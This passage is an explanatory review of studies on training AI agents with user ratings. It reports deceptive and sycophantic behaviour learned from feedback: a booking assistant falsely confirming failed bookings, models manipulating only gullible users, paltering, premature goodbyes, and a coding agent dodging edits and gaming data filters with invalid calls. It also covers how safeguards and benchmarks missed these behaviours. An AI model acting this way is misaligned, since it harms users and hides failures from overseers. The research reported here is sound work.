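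This is good evidence that real people can be satisfied with advice that harms them. It is weaker evidence about what training on real people's ratings would do, because a language model gave the feedback used in training. In a separate check, that model agreed with most people about which shop was better in all ten scenarios. The participants were also playing a role, in which they spent no money of their own, chose from a short menu of questions and received answers written in advance. A real shopper could look up the resolution on the product page, but one who didn't might never notice that the TV wasn't 8K, since nobody would tell them.

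### False claims and misleading true ones

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) re-examined the trained chatbots to find out which kinds of statement caused the harm. They made three versions of each of 1,200 shopping scenarios, in which the cheapest option had the feature the customer wanted, lacked it, or came with no information about it. For Llama-3-8B, they measured how often the chatbot said the option had the feature.

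| What the chatbot's product table showed | Said yes before training | Said yes after training |
|---|---|---|
| Has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The three cases were equally common, so the product table supported about 73% of the chatbot's positive answers before training and only 39% afterwards, which made a "yes" much less informative to customers.

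Training might have made the model worse at reading the product table. To check, the researchers asked it a multiple-choice question about the feature and used the probability it gave each answer as a measure of its belief. After training, the model made many more positive claims, even when it gave them a low probability. The paper's "Bullshit Index" is 1 minus the absolute correlation between belief and claim, so it is 0 when claims follow beliefs perfectly and 1 when they are unrelated. The index rose by 0.285 after training. The researchers conclude that the model mostly hadn't become confused about the facts. If so, better product data alone probably wouldn't make its answers honest.

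Some of the harm came from *paltering*, which means using true statements to mislead, as when an adviser praises a fund's past returns and leaves out its high risk. *Machine Bullshit* estimates how much customers' utility fell when a conversation contained paltering, holding three other kinds of misleading language fixed. The estimated loss grew from 0.49 before training to 0.89 afterwards, on a scale where an unsuitable purchase and a perfect one are 2 points apart. The loss from unverified claims stayed at about 0.5 to 0.6. A filter that looked only for false statements would therefore miss the most harmful kind of language.

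That estimate is less reliable than the table of false claims. It comes from comparing conversations that may differ in other ways, and it depends on a language model to identify paltering. Human raters agreed only slightly when they applied the paper's four categories, although the model's labels matched the raters' majority view 70% to 90% of the time. Checking whether a chatbot said "yes" about a missing feature takes far less judgment. The follow-up also reused the RLHS models, so it explains the original result but doesn't independently replicate it.

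### A booking assistant that hid its failures

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) found similar behaviour using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on feedback from simulated users. In each round, they collected conversations, picked out those with the best and worst feedback, and trained the model to produce more like the best and fewer like the worst.

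The experiments used four settings. In one, users described a problem such as a drug habit and wanted approval for it. In another, users asked whether to do something harmful, such as skipping essential medicine. A third involved political opinions. The fourth, a booking assistant, is the closest to a shopping agent.

The assistant could call a tool to book a flight or a restaurant table, but the tool always returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give negative feedback when the assistant mentioned the error. In one example, a couple wanted a table for their anniversary. The booking system was down, and the error message included an instruction not to give false information. After training, the assistant congratulated them and said it had booked the table.

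Lang and colleagues had described this problem in theory, with an agent that hides error messages from its evaluator. Here, ordinary feedback was enough to teach a model this kind of behaviour. The original model almost always behaved well in this setting, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. Besides falsely claiming success, the trained assistant sometimes acted as if it had never tried to book, or questioned whether the user should book at all. The couple would learn that they had no booking when they arrived at the restaurant, too late to affect the rating.

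The experiment didn't calculate a utility for each user. Another language model labelled most of the harmful behaviour, though a false confirmation of a failed booking is easy to judge.

### Targeting a small share of users

In the booking task, every user could be fooled because none could see the tool's response. Williams and colleagues also studied what happens when only a few users are "gameable", meaning that they reward bad behaviour. They used the therapy-like setting, where most simulated users now gave good feedback for sound advice and a minority gave it for harmful validation. The model also saw notes on each user that described some as gullible and others as independent.

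The model learned to treat gameable users differently from others even when only 2% of users were gameable. In one test, the researchers gave it the same message from a chef who had been shouting at his staff and his wife, but changed the notes describing him. When the notes described an independent person, the model praised him for recognising the harm and offered to help him find its causes. When they described a gullible person, it blamed his family and staff and told him to assert his dominance.

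Such behaviour is hard to find by sampling. If 2% of users are gameable, a developer who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of seeing none with those users. The behaviour is also hard to see in average scores, because the model behaves normally with everyone else.

Further experiments, in which half the users were gameable, suggested that a model can identify them from less obvious clues, such as small differences in the first message or in the user's reply. A shopping agent with a memory of past purchases would have many clues about which customers never check a specification. However, Williams and colleagues did not test this kind of targeting in the booking task, and a purchase record would rarely identify a gullible shopper as clearly as the notes in their experiment did.

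### Safeguards that failed or backfired

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing standard safety examples into the training data. This did little to reduce harmful behaviour, even when the examples made up 75% of the data. But it did improve the models' scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so a developer who relied on those tests could have mistaken a harmful model for a safer one. Even without the safety examples, training on user feedback often had no effect on these scores. The model that targeted 2% of users scored the same as the original model.

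Next they used a second model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before each round of training. They tried four versions of this filter, including one with a written set of principles and one that graded harm from 1 to 5. Filtering often helped, but no version was best in every setting.

In the booking task, filtering could stop the false confirmations, but the assistant then learned to talk users out of booking. One user was considering a weekend pass for a film festival and wondered whether reading subtitles would be tiring. After the booking tool failed, the assistant agreed that subtitles could be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film or a trailer first. That sounds like thoughtful advice, and the filter was poor at recognising such behaviour as harmful.

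Filtering also failed in some cases where the judge could detect the harm. In the therapy-like and political settings, filtering removed much of the harmful material, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline examples that remained.

### Sales pitches for simulated customers

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied competition for customers rather than for ratings. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to write sales pitches from Amazon descriptions of electronics, and instructed the models to stay truthful. For each product, 20 simulated customers compared two pitches, commented on them and chose one. One training method used only the pitches that most customers preferred. The other also trained the model to predict the customers' comments.

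El and Zou then measured how often each trained model's pitch beat the original model's, and had GPT-4o check the pitches for misrepresentation.

| Model and training | Win rate above 50% | Misrepresentation before | Misrepresentation after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, preferred pitches | 0.08 points | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Qwen, with comments | 0.52 points | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Llama, preferred pitches | 6.26 points | 2.28% | 2.41% |
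| Llama, with comments | 5.93 points | 2.28% | 2.60% |

The paper's summary reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different versions of Llama. The sales figure is for the version trained on preferred pitches, and the deception figure is for the version trained with comments. The 14.0% is also a relative increase, equal to about three more misleading pitches among the 1,024 in the test. El and Zou ran the check three times, and in two of the runs the rate was 2.54% before and after training with comments. Qwen had larger relative increases in deceptive marketing, but its sales barely rose.

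A second set of simulated customers, described by age, income and similar details, gave clearer evidence in one case. Llama's misrepresentation rate rose from 2.44% to 3.58% after training with comments, and the rate in all three runs after training was higher than in any run before it. The other three combinations of model and method showed small increases within the variation between runs.

The sales results are much weaker evidence than RLHS that training for approval causes false claims. The different settings may explain part of the gap. A customer in RLHS had one decisive requirement, so a single false "yes" could win the sale. El and Zou's customers had personalities but no fixed requirement, so general praise might work just as well. In one example, the original pitch for a watch case didn't mention its material. After training on preferred pitches, the pitch mentioned "high-quality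 materials". After training with comments, it said the case was silicone, which wasn't in the product description. A buyer can check whether the case is silicone, but "high-quality" is as vague as "good value", so a check for false statements would probably not flag it.

The persuasive effect carried over to people, who preferred the pitches from the Llama model trained with comments in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). El and Zou did not test whether those people would have been happy with the products. They note that real users have outside knowledge and can punish invented claims, so replacing simulated feedback with real feedback might reduce the problem.

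### Why these designs find overclaiming and miss caution

The tasks gave the models many chances to overclaim and almost none to be cautious. A test for caution needs at least one option that is riskier than the safe choice but better on average, such as a refurbished laptop with an 80% chance of working well. The shops in RLHS had no such option, because a product either met the requirement or didn't, and extra quality didn't count.

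The dishwasher example comes closest, since the customer was content with a suitable but unnecessarily expensive model. But the customer overpaid because the chatbot didn't mention a cheaper model that was no riskier. The booking assistant also looked cautious when it discouraged users from booking, though it had already failed to make the booking and was trying to avoid a complaint.

The customers' goals, such as 8K resolution, were also unusually clear. A vague request could make overclaiming easier, because the agent can praise a product without saying anything clearly false. It could also weaken the incentive to overclaim, because the sale doesn't depend on any single claim. None of these experiments varied how vague the request was, so they can't show which effect is larger.

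Finally, the results depend on how much the user can check. Customers in RLHS had to rely on the chatbot for every feature except, in some versions, the price. This assumption is more realistic for battery life or durability than for screen resolution, which most shops list on the product page.

### Evidence from newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the RLHS experiment on a leading model from 2026. The closest newer training study, *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), used a different reward, which was profit. Language models bargained over goods such as rice and soap by exchanging prices and messages. After training, Qwen3-8B got better deals but was less honest. Training the buyer and seller together favoured the seller and reduced their total gain.

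Profit is a real outcome for the side that earns it, so this dishonesty did not come from a mistaken satisfaction score. Measuring one person's outcomes accurately doesn't protect anyone else in the conversation. A shop's agent could score well on a perfect measure of the shop's profit and still mislead the customer.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues also tested larger models without further training, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. When only one side knew both parties' price limits, that side averaged between 1.0 and 1.3 on an honesty scale from 0 to 4, where 1 means misleading but technically true. This didn't get the better-informed side better deals, since the less-informed side usually took the larger share. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026), 12.6% of 2,583 emails between simulated businesses run by AI agents were misaligned, mostly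 because of false factual claims. More capable models were no less likely to send misaligned emails.

Developers can also produce this behaviour with a single instruction. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) first recorded which of two options a model recommended to a customer, then secretly told it to promote the other. In one example, an airline customer short of money could take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. The model recommended the refund every time until it received the instruction, and then cited the customer's tight finances as a reason to take the voucher. Of 15 models, 14 followed such instructions. Three Gemini models did so in 86.5% to 91.4% of replies when the instruction didn't ask them to hide the goal, but GPT-6.1 Sol promoted the operator's choice in at most 2.1% of replies under any version of the instruction.

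Jiang and colleagues cite an experiment by Sabour and colleagues that measured both people's opinions and their choices. Advisers based on GPT-4o, instructed to pursue a hidden objective, raised the odds that participants chose the worse option by five to eight times, yet participants still rated them as helpful. The RLHS study found a similar gap between ratings and outcomes with smaller models, but its cause was training on ratings rather than an instruction.

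The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says only that RLHF "may" reward models for manipulating users. That caution is reasonable for current models, because testing a model with prompts can't show how training would change it. GPT-6.1 Sol resisted an instruction to push the worse option, but it had not been repeatedly trained with rewards for pushing it. The Llama model in the booking experiment had also behaved well before its training began.

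## Ratings from real users in product updates and field experiments

In most of the training experiments, a language model simulated the customer and generated the ratings. Companies also train models on ratings from real users, and a few have published the results.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days after completing the rollout. The update had made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

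OpenAI trains its chat models on several rewards at once, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also included fresher data and changes to memory. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

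A reward can lose influence when other parts of training change, even if the reward itself stays the same. In an invented example, a user asks whether a $1,200 laptop is good value, and the primary reward scores an honest "no" 6 points above a flattering "yes". Three changes to training then add 2, 2 and 3 points to the flattering answer. Each change alone leaves the honest answer ahead, so testing them one at a time would reveal no problem. Together they add 7 points, which puts the flattering answer ahead by 1, and training starts to push the model towards it. OpenAI tests many adjustments independently before combining them, and each of the April changes had looked beneficial by itself.

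OpenAI tested the combined model too. Its offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared prompts, generally looked good, but none of its release tests specifically tracked sycophancy. It then ran an A/B test, giving a small number of users the new model and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The users who got the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and released it.

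The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this fault. It relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and how much people used the model. Training on thumbs-up ratings should improve a model's thumbs ratings whether or not its answers get better. Users were also more likely to return daily to this version, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

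The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see from early use that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

### What OpenAI established about the cause

OpenAI is less certain about what caused the sycophancy than about what it changed, how its tests came out and why it released the model. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published within days of the rollback, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. The longer post of 2 May gives an "early assessment" that each change may have played a part once combined with the others. It adds that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift, and that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

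Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a firmer account. They report that OpenAI's teams examined the update and found that training had put too much weight on exchanges that users liked. But neither their article nor OpenAI's posts mention a model trained with all the other changes but without the thumbs reward. Because several things changed at once, an outsider can't tell without that comparison how much of the sycophancy the ratings caused.

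Even that comparison could mislead. In the laptop example, removing any one of the three changes makes the honest answer rank first again. A developer who removed the thumbs reward and saw the flattery disappear might blame the reward alone, although it could not have produced the flattery without the other two changes.

The model was already sycophantic before the update. OpenAI restored a version from late March, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries count among the updates that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had described as too sycophantic. The April reward therefore probably strengthened an existing tendency.

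### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, invite some users to try models before release, and explain the known limitations of each update. In its first post, OpenAI had promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily.

OpenAI reported in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that by August it had changed how it used feedback and was working on measures of long-term usefulness. It also said that it tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. That measure has a weakness, since the withdrawn version of GPT-4o had done well on daily returns. A return visit comes later than a thumbs-up, but it doesn't show whether the earlier advice worked.

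OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company scored responses to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as part of the reward in training GPT-5. On a fixed set of prompts, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052, where lower is better. In early trials with real traffic, sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paid users. This is good evidence that a developer can train against a fault once it can measure it.

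Some users found GPT-5 cold. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that included a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o in February 2026, about 0.1% of ChatGPT users still chose it every day, and some of them protested, according to Fortune (2026). Their preference had lasted beyond a first impression, but it doesn't prove that the model harmed them, because people can value warmth without wanting false praise.

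### Training on "Love" reactions

Meta ran a more controlled test, reported in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). It trained three versions of a Llama 3 model that differed only in the weight on a reward for pleasing users.

The signal was the "Love" reaction, a heart that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to a reply. About one reply in a thousand gets a heart. The researchers chose it over the thumbs-up partly because it was more strongly associated with new users still being active in their second week. They collected a million examples, a tenth of them with a heart, and trained a reward model called P[Love] to estimate the probability *p* that a reply would get one. The training penalty was −log *p* for a reply with a heart and −log(1 − *p*) for one without. A reply without a heart therefore counted as a negative example, although someone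 who gets good laptop advice may buy the laptop without reacting to the reply.

P[Love]'s average score correlated strongly (0.95) with the measured change in Love reactions across ten earlier versions of the chatbot. However, P[Love] was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones, and the researchers concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone or style.

All three versions weighted the helpfulness reward at 0.7 and the safety reward at 0.3, but they weighted the Love reward at 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Meta then randomly assigned users to the three versions, each of which received at least a million prompts.

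| Weight on Love reward | Change in Love reactions | Replies containing "bye" | Helpfulness score | Safety violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none (baseline) | 0.72% | 1.53 | 11.4% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | 1.46 | 12.8% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | 1.28 | 12.7% |

The helpfulness and safety figures come from separate tests on fixed sets of prompts. Only the Love weight differed, so these figures are better evidence about cause than the GPT-4o update. Adding a reward for pleasing users made the model less helpful even though the weight on helpfulness stayed the same. Han and colleagues explain that optimising more for one reward leaves less room to optimise for the others. OpenAI suspected that something similar had happened to its primary signal.

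The helpfulness reward model used the Bradley–Terry formula, so score gaps convert roughly into preference rates. A gap of 0.07 means that a rater would prefer the baseline's reply about 52% of the time, and a gap of 0.25 means about 56%. The average drop in helpfulness was therefore small at the lower weight and modest at the higher one.

The model got some of its hearts by saying goodbye. People often leave a heart as they end a conversation, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one in the training data. The model learned to say goodbye too soon. In one case it answered a greeting by telling the user that it had been nice to chat and wishing them a wonderful day. In another, the version with the highest weight received several messages of gibberish and said goodbye after each one.

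The gain in hearts was also small in absolute terms because hearts are rare. If the published rates applied to the same million replies, the highest weight would produce about 280 more hearts and about 21,000 more replies containing "bye".

Han and colleagues found visible reward hacking only at the higher weight, but the share of replies containing "bye" had already nearly tripled at the lower weight. Both Love-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Some of those questions were routine offers of further help, which users may not miss. But a shopping agent that asks fewer questions about a vague request might never learn the traveller's budget.

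### A coding agent that learned to avoid risky edits

Another reward based on users' behaviour had the opposite effect on questions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company Cursor trains its coding agent, Composer, on the responses of programmers who use it. Cursor can release a retrained version as often as every five hours.

Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made to users' code. A bad edit could lower the reward, but Composer lost nothing for code it didn't write. It learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Asking is often the right response to an ambiguous request, but under this reward asking never became worse than editing. Editing rates fall steeply if nobody corrects such an incentive. Cursor noticed the trend through its monitoring and changed the reward.

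This is perhaps the closest published case of an agent learning caution from real users' responses. It differs from the choice between two laptops because Composer avoided acting, whereas a cautious shopping agent would recommend the safe laptop. The incentives are similar, though, because both agents lose reward for a visible failure but not for missing a benefit that the user never sees. The flaw lay in how Cursor calculated the reward, so other rewards based on user feedback might not share it.

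Composer also exploited the way Cursor selected its training data. Cursor originally discarded any attempt that contained an invalid tool call, such as a badly formed command to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls when it was likely to fail, so those failures were left out of training. Cursor fixed this by keeping those attempts as negative examples.

### Ratings from users who regretted taking advice

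Some real ratings come from people who have already seen a bad result. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched more than 500,000 interactions that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They looked for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs or lead them to let the AI make moral judgments or personal decisions for them. In a wider sample of Claude conversations, the most common severe risk was that of false beliefs, which occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

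Rated conversations with a moderate or severe risk of these kinds received a higher share of thumbs-up than average, as did conversations in which users appeared to have adopted a false belief. The share was far below average when users had acted against their own values. In many of these cases, users showed signs of regret. Some, for instance, had sent a message Claude drafted and then felt it didn't sound like them.

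This fits the difference between immediate and hindsight ratings in the simulated shops, but the evidence is weaker because nobody assigned users to different kinds of answer. People who ask a chatbot to confirm a theory may rate any answer generously. Sharma and colleagues also note that they don't know how the same users would have rated a more careful answer.

They then tested whether a reward model trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers would favour the risky behaviour. The test used 360 artificial prompts designed to tempt a model into taking over a user's judgment. Picking the candidate answer with the highest score did not much change how often the behaviour occurred. Training directly on users' thumbs ratings might therefore give a worse result than using this reward model, although neither would reliably discourage the behaviour.

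### Experiments on flattering advice

Randomised experiments can show whether flattery itself raises ratings. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) began by measuring how often 11 models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. The models included GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama.

On general questions about personal matters, human answers endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48% higher. The researchers also selected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged each poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. On statements describing harmful acts, such as forging a signature, the models endorsed the act 47% of the time.

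The paper's main figure is that models affirm users' actions 49% more often than people do. This seems to mean percentage points, since it is close to the average of the three results. On the general questions, that would put the models at about 87% and people at 39%. The rates count only answers that clearly took a side. The typical model gave such answers to about 885 of the 3,027 general questions, so the 87% is a share of those answers rather than of all answers.

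Three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States then tested the effects of such answers. In two of them, participants imagined being in a conflict where most people had judged them to be wrong, and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people described a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight turns with a chatbot that was randomly set to be sycophantic or not.

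| Measure in the live conversations | Effect of the sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | about 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | about 10% lower |
| Rating of the answer's quality | about 9% higher |
| Likelihood of returning with similar questions | about 13% higher |

People also trusted the sycophantic chatbot's competence and integrity more. Some described it as objective or fair, although it only supported their side. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received support.

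These results show that sycophancy can raise immediate ratings without improving the user's situation. A reward based on quality ratings, trust or return visits would have favoured the sycophantic chatbot. The same could happen in a shop if a traveller who has nearly decided on an expensive laptop asks the agent whether it's good value. An agent that says yes may get a better rating than one that points out a cheaper model.

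In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Participants trusted the supposed AI less, but the reply changed their views of the conflict by about the same amount whichever label they saw. Telling users that a shopping agent's advice comes from an AI might likewise make them more sceptical in general without making them better at resisting flattery.

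The experiments compared approving replies with disapproving ones and left out neutral ones, because participants often took those as support. They therefore can't show whether people would prefer a sycophantic answer to one that tactfully set out both sides. The researchers also measured intentions soon after the conversation and did not follow the relationships afterwards. In the live conversations, some participants may have been in the right. The researchers did not train any model on the ratings, although they argue that such training has probably already made models more sycophantic.

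### Project Deal

Flattery raises ratings without improving the result. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) examined a difference in results that did not show up in ratings. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees let AI agents buy and sell their belongings. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell or buy and at what prices. Each agent then had $100 to spend and posted listings, haggled and closed deals without checking with its owner.

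Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model. Participants saw the results of all four markets and answered a survey before they learned which one was real. They then exchanged the goods traded in the real market, an all-Opus one where agents had made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

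Anthropic compared items that sold in more than one market and estimated that an Opus agent got $2.68 more than a Haiku agent when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying. The median price was $12, so each gap was at least a fifth of a typical sale price. A broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $38 with a Haiku agent and $65 with an Opus agent. These estimates could be somewhat too high if Opus agents were also better at finding good opportunities, because Anthropic randomly assigned the agents but not the deals they reached.

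Participants' ratings barely reflected the difference. On a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), the average fairness rating was 4.05 for Opus agents' deals and 4.06 for Haiku agents' deals. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one of the mixed markets and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked everything they had bought and sold with Opus higher, and 11 ranked what they had bought and sold with Haiku higher.

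A reward for "good value" has to be higher for a better deal. If the $65 sale and the $38 sale get the same rating, training on those ratings won't favour the agent that got $65. It will instead favour whatever else raises ratings, such as a friendlier tone, which seems to account for many of the extra hearts Meta's chatbot received. LOFA's purchase reward could also be the same for both agents, since both sold the bike.

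Part of the problem is that Anthropic asked about fairness. A fair deal suits both sides, and an extra $2.68 for the seller is $2.68 less for the buyer. An average near 4 could also hide some deals that seemed unfair to the buyer and others that seemed unfair to the seller. A better question for this purpose would be whether the agent got its owner a good price, but to answer that, the bike's seller would need to know what another agent could have got.

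Satisfaction ratings were 0.217 points higher on a seven-point scale when Opus made the deal, but the difference was not statistically significant. The published figures imply a margin of error of about half a point either way, so the true effect could be zero or fairly large. The rankings are also uncertain. Even if 61% of people really preferred the Opus bundle, as in this sample, a survey of 28 would give a significant result only about one time in six. A company with millions of ratings might find a real preference that Anthropic's survey was too small to detect.

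The 11 people who preferred the Haiku bundle weren't necessarily mistaken either. Their two bundles could contain different goods, and getting something they wanted may have mattered more to them than a few dollars. Prices also leave out other aspects of value. One agent bought its owner the exact snowboard he already had. It had guessed his taste impressively well, but he probably wouldn't have made that purchase himself.

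Project Deal shows that people can be content with an agent that gets them worse prices, much as the RLHS participants gave two very different chatbots similar immediate ratings. It doesn't show reward hacking, because Anthropic trained no model on these ratings. Project Deal's participants were volunteers from an AI company trading mostly cheap items with colleagues, and they might have looked more closely at the price of something expensive, such as a $1,200 laptop.

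### The case for using user feedback

Users notice many faults. OpenAI defends its thumbs data by saying that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Meta's figures offer some support for this. Among new users, a thumbs-down share 10 percentage points higher was associated with 7% lower odds of still using the chatbot in the second week. This is only a correlation, and people may leave for other reasons, but it suggests that the ratings weren't random.

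Cursor's results are stronger because they come from an A/B test. After training on users' responses, Composer's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. An edit that stays in the code has survived at least some use, so keeping it is closer to a hindsight rating than a thumbs-up is. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulation because they are trying to get something done, and that each attempt to exploit the reward works like a bug report. This argument is most convincing when users can see a fault quickly. Composer's users typically respond within an hour of an edit, much sooner than a shopper could judge a laptop.

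Users can also give an honest answer a thumbs-down. In the booking experiment, simulated users gave negative feedback when the assistant admitted the system had failed. Meta found a similar bias in real reactions, since P[Love] sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals.

With Meta's lower weight on user feedback, helpfulness fell only slightly, but safety violations rose by about as much as at the higher weight. Han and colleagues don't give margins of error for either increase. How well a small weight limits the damage also depends on the other rewards. Meta had separate measures of helpfulness and safety to counter the Love reward. If a shopping agent's other rewards check only the product type and a price cap, even a small weight on satisfaction could decide between two laptops that both pass.

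User feedback also helped expose GPT-4o's flattery. People in the A/B test had seemed happy with the model, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that vocal users complained about the flattery as soon as OpenAI released the model. One user tested it by asking whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and it replied that the idea had potential.

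## Whether a reward built for one task works in others

Building a reward takes data and repeated repairs, so developers have good reason to reuse one. A reward that trains a good laptop adviser might be reused for hotel bookings, for a laptop shopper with a different priority, or for customers unlike those who supplied the ratings. Each change makes a different part of the reward unsuitable. In a new domain, the reward's terms may not refer to anything, because they name laptop features. With a new objective, the terms still make sense, but their weights express the wrong trade-off. With new users, the terms and the objective may both be fine, but the ratings came from people with different tastes.

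### One laptop reward in three new settings

Suppose the traveller wants a good-value hotel for a conference and asks an agent that uses the "best-value" formula from MACS. Hotel rooms have no memory or graphics hardware, so every hotel gets a specification score of zero. The search finds a $120 room 50 minutes from the conference and a $150 room next door, with equal ratings and the same number of reviews. The formula has no term for location, and its default weight on price is 0.35, so the cheaper, distant hotel scores 0.35 higher. Because the formula still returns a number, the developer gets no warning.

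Price seems to carry over from buying laptops to booking hotels, but its meaning changes. A laptop usually has one price, while the cost of a hotel stay depends on the dates, the taxes and whether the traveller can cancel. People can return a disappointing laptop but not a night in a noisy room, so the same chance of disappointment should count for more when booking a hotel. Inverse reward design starts from this problem. It treats a written reward as evidence of what its designer wanted in the situations they had in mind.

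Now suppose the traveller asks for the laptop "least likely to fail". They now want caution, which was a fault when they wanted the best laptop on average. Say laptop P has a 3% chance of failing within three years and the cheaper laptop Q has a 12% chance. The additive shopping formula scores them equally, and the price ratio gives P 0.70 and Q 1. Subtracting the chance of failure from the price ratio still leaves Q ahead, by 0.88 to 0.67. P scores higher only if the designer multiplies the chance of failure by more than about 3.4 before subtracting it.

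A reward trained on one mix of users can be wrong for new users. Suppose a company trains a reward model on people's choices between P and Q. Students make up 80% of the raters, and nine in ten of them prefer Q, which is cheaper. The other raters work on a laptop all day, and nine in ten of them prefer P. Overall, 74% of choices favour Q, so the Bradley–Terry formula gives Q a reward about 1.05 higher than P's. If the company then offers the agent only to people who work on laptops all day, the reward model still scores Q higher, although nine in ten of them would prefer P.

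### UserRL's eight environments

In *UserRL*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested how well one training method works across very different tasks. They built eight environments in which an agent helps, questions or argues with a user, usually played by a language model. They trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on five environments together and kept the other three for testing. One of the five, TravelGym, reuses the travel tasks from UserBench.

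| Environment | The agent's task | What earns reward in a turn |
|---|---|---|
| TravelGym | Learn a traveller's preferences and choose options | 0.2 for a useful question or search, 1 for the best option, 0.8 for another suitable one |
| TurtleGym | Work out the hidden twist in a story | Any improvement on the agent's best explanation so far |
| FunctionGym | Work out a hidden rule for four numbers | 1 for the right answer to a test case |
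| TauGym | Handle airline and retail requests with tools | The score from an existing test, τ-bench |
| PersuadeGym | Argue a user out of a strong opinion | One sixth for each step towards disagreement on a seven-level scale |
| IntentionGym (test only) | Ask about what a vague request leaves out | 1, 0.7 or 0.4 for a missing detail, depending on its importance, with a deduction for asking about several at once |
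| TelepathyGym (test only) | Guess what the user is thinking of | 1 for a correct guess |
| SearchGym (test only) | Answer factual questions by searching the web | 1 for a correct answer |

The turn rewards differ because progress means something different in each environment, and some would do harm elsewhere. For example, a shopping agent trained with PersuadeGym's reward would be rewarded for talking the traveller out of wanting a light laptop.

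Training also needs a score for the whole conversation and a way to divide the credit among its turns. Qian and colleagues used the same options for these in every environment. The conversation's score was either the plain sum of its turn rewards or a discounted sum that favours early progress:

score = r₁ + 0.8r₂ + 0.8²r₃ + …

They divided the credit among turns in one of three ways. The first gave every turn the same amount. The second gave each turn the discounted total of its own reward and those that followed. The third rescaled each turn's own reward so that a turn that earned nothing still got 0.5. They also tried using the turn rewards unchanged, but training quickly collapsed because so many turns earned zero. In FunctionGym, for example, trying out numbers earns nothing, though the agent must do it to find the rule.

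The same discount can penalise patient questioning in one environment but not in another. Suppose an agent in TravelGym takes several steps worth 0.2 each and then picks the best hotel, the only thing the traveller needs. Its discounted score is exactly 1 however many steps it takes, because each 0.2 makes up for the delay. In FunctionGym, a correct answer after five unrewarded steps scores only 0.8⁵, or about 0.33.

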